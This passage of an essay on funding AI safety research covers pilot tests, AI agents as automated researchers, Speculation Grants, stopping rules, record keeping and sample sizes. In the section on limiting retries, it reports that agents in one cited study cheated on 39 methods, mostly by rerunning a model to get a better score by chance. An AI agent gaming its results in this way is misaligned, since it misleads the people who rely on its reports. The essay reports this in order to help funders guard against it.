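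Ideas that experts favour can also fail. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for fixing seven known faults in AI models. For three of the faults, no idea improved results on every safety test without clearly damaging the model's general abilities. The 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, so some ideas might have worked on a second attempt. The study also tested 1,601 methods proposed by AI agents, with about 30 minutes of training for each. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the team paid people $150 an hour.

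These prices change the pilot calculation only modestly. If the $50,000 pilot were free and just as accurate, the plan's value would rise from $476,000 to $526,000. The funder would gain more by repeating the test. If it ran three independent pilots and required two passes, 90% of good ideas and only 3% of bad ones would get through. The chance of success after a pass would rise to 40%, and the plan would be worth about $670,000.

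Repeated tests by AI agents are only partly independent. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave many agents the same stock-market data and hypotheses, and let each choose how to measure the answer. After a round of peer review, 42% switched to a different measure, but the agents still did not converge. For one hypothesis, however, 34 of 35 agents chose the same measure. Running a pilot several times will therefore average out some of the agents' arbitrary choices, but not the habits they share. Using models from different companies should help a little.

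The greater danger for implausible ideas is that agents give up on them too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers judged that both results fell far short of publication. Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis and dropped it within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

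The study covered only two questions, and its models were older than those Kanke used. According to *ResearchGym* (2026), other common faults are changing several things at once and not checking that the standard method gives its usual result. A funder should therefore set the size of the test and the comparison method in advance, and have a person read the code before accepting a failure as final.

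A model's opinion of a proposal is no substitute for a test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that a leading model picked the same safety proposal as experienced researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Even a model that always agreed with the experienced researchers would only repeat their rejections.

### Speculation Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) pays for early work through its Speculation Grants. It gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets that total roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. Any one of them can approve a grant, sometimes within a week of the application. SFF says most recipients get the money within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months. If the grant recommended in the next round is larger, SFF pays the difference. If it is smaller, the applicant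 keeps the advance.

A Speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on how the recommenders in the next S-Process round judge the Speculator's grants. In the fund's example, a Speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant, which leaves $150,000. The recommenders later judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 put to the round's best use. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, decides how generously to refill the budgets. If he pays three times the assessed value, the Speculator gets $99,000 and has $249,000. If the recommenders had seen no value in the grant, the budget would have stayed at $150,000.

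Speculators and recommenders seem to agree most of the time. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million, and only $0.59 million of Speculation Grants went beyond what the round supported. In 2024 it recommended $19.01 million, and the excess was $0.85 million. The scheme therefore speeds up grants at little cost, but it probably does less for projects that most recommenders find implausible.

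The rules discourage such projects because they reward a Speculator for predicting what the recommenders will think a few months later, not what the project will achieve. A Speculator with $200,000 who makes four $50,000 grants that the recommenders consider worthless has nothing left, even if one of the projects later succeeds. The fund could fix this by adjusting budgets again after two or three years, when some results are known. In the meantime, a Speculator could use the grant to pay for a pilot, so that the recommenders have a result to judge as well as an idea.

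### When to stop

Before a pilot starts, the funder and the applicant should agree which results would lead to a full grant, which would call for a larger test and which would end the project. Without the middle category, too much depends on the exact threshold. In Kanke's study, four sets of agents tested the same hypothesis, and AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three sets had required a difference of five percentage points and met that threshold, while the fourth had required eight and fell short.

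The agreement should also limit how many times the applicant can try. A bad idea with a 10% chance of passing a test has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and a 65% chance in ten. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating on 39 methods, and in 26 of these cases the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a better score by chance. People can do this too, without thinking of it as cheating. If the applicant changes the method after a failure, the funder can pay for another pilot, but it should count the earlier attempt when it judges the result.

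A project that has received a grant is harder to stop. Money already spent should not affect the decision, but the cost of finishing falls as the work goes on. If a funder has spent $600,000 on a $1 million project, finishing it costs $400,000, and a 1% chance of a $40 million success is enough to justify that. This reasoning is sound if the 1% estimate is unbiased. But the people making the estimate may lose their jobs or look foolish if the project ends, and they can use the same argument each time they need another $400,000.

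Grantmakers also get to know and like the people they fund. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI for longer than it had first expected, though not necessarily for this reason.

A funder can resist this pressure by setting a maximum total in advance and asking someone who did not approve the first grant to estimate the remaining chance of success. A few months of funding to wind down would make it easier to end a project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application for every round and changes its recommenders each time, so the people who judge a renewal often have no earlier decision to defend. They may also understand the project less well. A rule set in advance should allow exceptions for accidents, as ARPA-E's did, but the grantmaker should have to justify each exception in writing.

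### Keeping records

To learn from its decisions, a funder has to record some things before it knows the results:

- each reviewer's probability that the project will succeed, from before any discussion;
- what would count as success, and by what date;
- each reviewer's main objection;
- who overruled the reviewers, if anyone did, and why.

Later, judges who have not seen the forecasts can decide whether each project succeeded. The funder can then score each reviewer by the average squared difference between their probabilities and the results (the Brier score; lower is better). A reviewer who gave a project a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it fails and 0.81 if it succeeds. A reviewer's average should be lower than the score they would get by giving every project the overall success rate. In Kanke's study, the agents that proposed the experiments scored 0.192 when forecasting the results, while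 a forecast based on the overall rate scored 0.240.

It also helps to group decisions to overrule reviewers by reason. A funder may find that it does well when it overrules an objection to an unfamiliar method, but badly when it overrules reviewers because the applicant seemed impressive.

Selection records often compare one judgment with another. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares results from a test taken by about 394 applicants to an AI safety fellowship with rankings from later in the selection process. This comparison is useful and quick, but it doesn't show whether the highest-ranked applicants did the best research.

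Funders also need to follow up rejected applicants, but a random sample is enough. AISI could trace 100 of the roughly 740 applicants it turned down. If five of their projects proved worth funding, the share among all the rejected projects would probably be between 2% and 11%. If none did, it would probably be below 4%.

Many rejected projects never go ahead, so tracking what rejected applicants do later will miss some good ideas. To find more of them, a funder could, with the applicants' permission, have AI agents test a random sample of rejected ideas, including those with the worst scores. This would work only for ideas with quick, measurable results, and the tests would have to be good enough that bold ideas didn't fail because they were poorly tested.

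Records of failed tests should include the model used and the date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating failed experiments as new models arrive, because a failure may reflect the agent's limits rather than the idea's. It also recommends spending part of the budget on checking the agents' results.

### How much a funder can learn

The formula for test questions also works for projects. A funder needs about 200 projects in each group to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 20% one with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round with just over 100 proposals, most of which presumably weren't funded.

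Long shots are even harder to study. If the Alignment Project set aside 5% of its funding for them, it would need 67 rounds to fund 200 at its average grant size, or about seven rounds if it funded £50,000 pilots instead. To tell a 2% success rate from a 4% one, it would need more than 1,100 projects in each group.

Larger funders have the same problem. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through a hypothetical trial in a British health research programme, where either a committee or a lottery would choose among fundable proposals. A 90% chance of detecting a moderate improvement in benefit to patients (0.4 standard deviations) would require 132 funded projects in each group, or 1,320 applications in total if one in five succeeds. A large funder with four panels would need 7.3 years to award the grants, and the final results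 would arrive in about year 17.

Funders could reach these numbers sooner by pooling their data. Ten AI safety funders that each contributed 20 long shots and 20 ordinary projects would together have the 200 needed in each group. They would have to ask reviewers the same questions and agree on what counts as success. They should also compare the two groups within each funder before combining the results. Otherwise, a selective funder that makes mostly ordinary grants could make ordinary projects look better than they are.

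*AFIRE*, a programme of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) that runs until the end of 2027, helps funders run joint experiments and is preparing a standard set of outcomes for studies of lotteries. It is also setting up a shadow experiment, in which funders make their usual decisions and record the decisions they would have made under a different procedure. The experiment will test how well funders' staff can predict which applications outside reviewers will reject. An AI safety funder could test a champion rule in the same way, to see which extra proposals it would have funded under the rule before spending any money on them. It would still have to fund some of those proposals, or track the ones that went ahead without its money, to learn whether they were any good.

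Measuring progress earlier would shorten the wait. After six months, a funder could check whether a project had passed its pilot or whether another team had reproduced the result. But a difference is harder to detect with an early measure that only loosely predicts later success. If the measure's correlation with the eventual benefit is 0.5, an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations in the benefit might show up as only 0.2 in the early measure. Stafford and colleagues' trial would then need about four times as many projects, or roughly 530 in each group. Early measures therefore make pooling more necessary for AI safety funders, who should check these measures against later results before relying on them.
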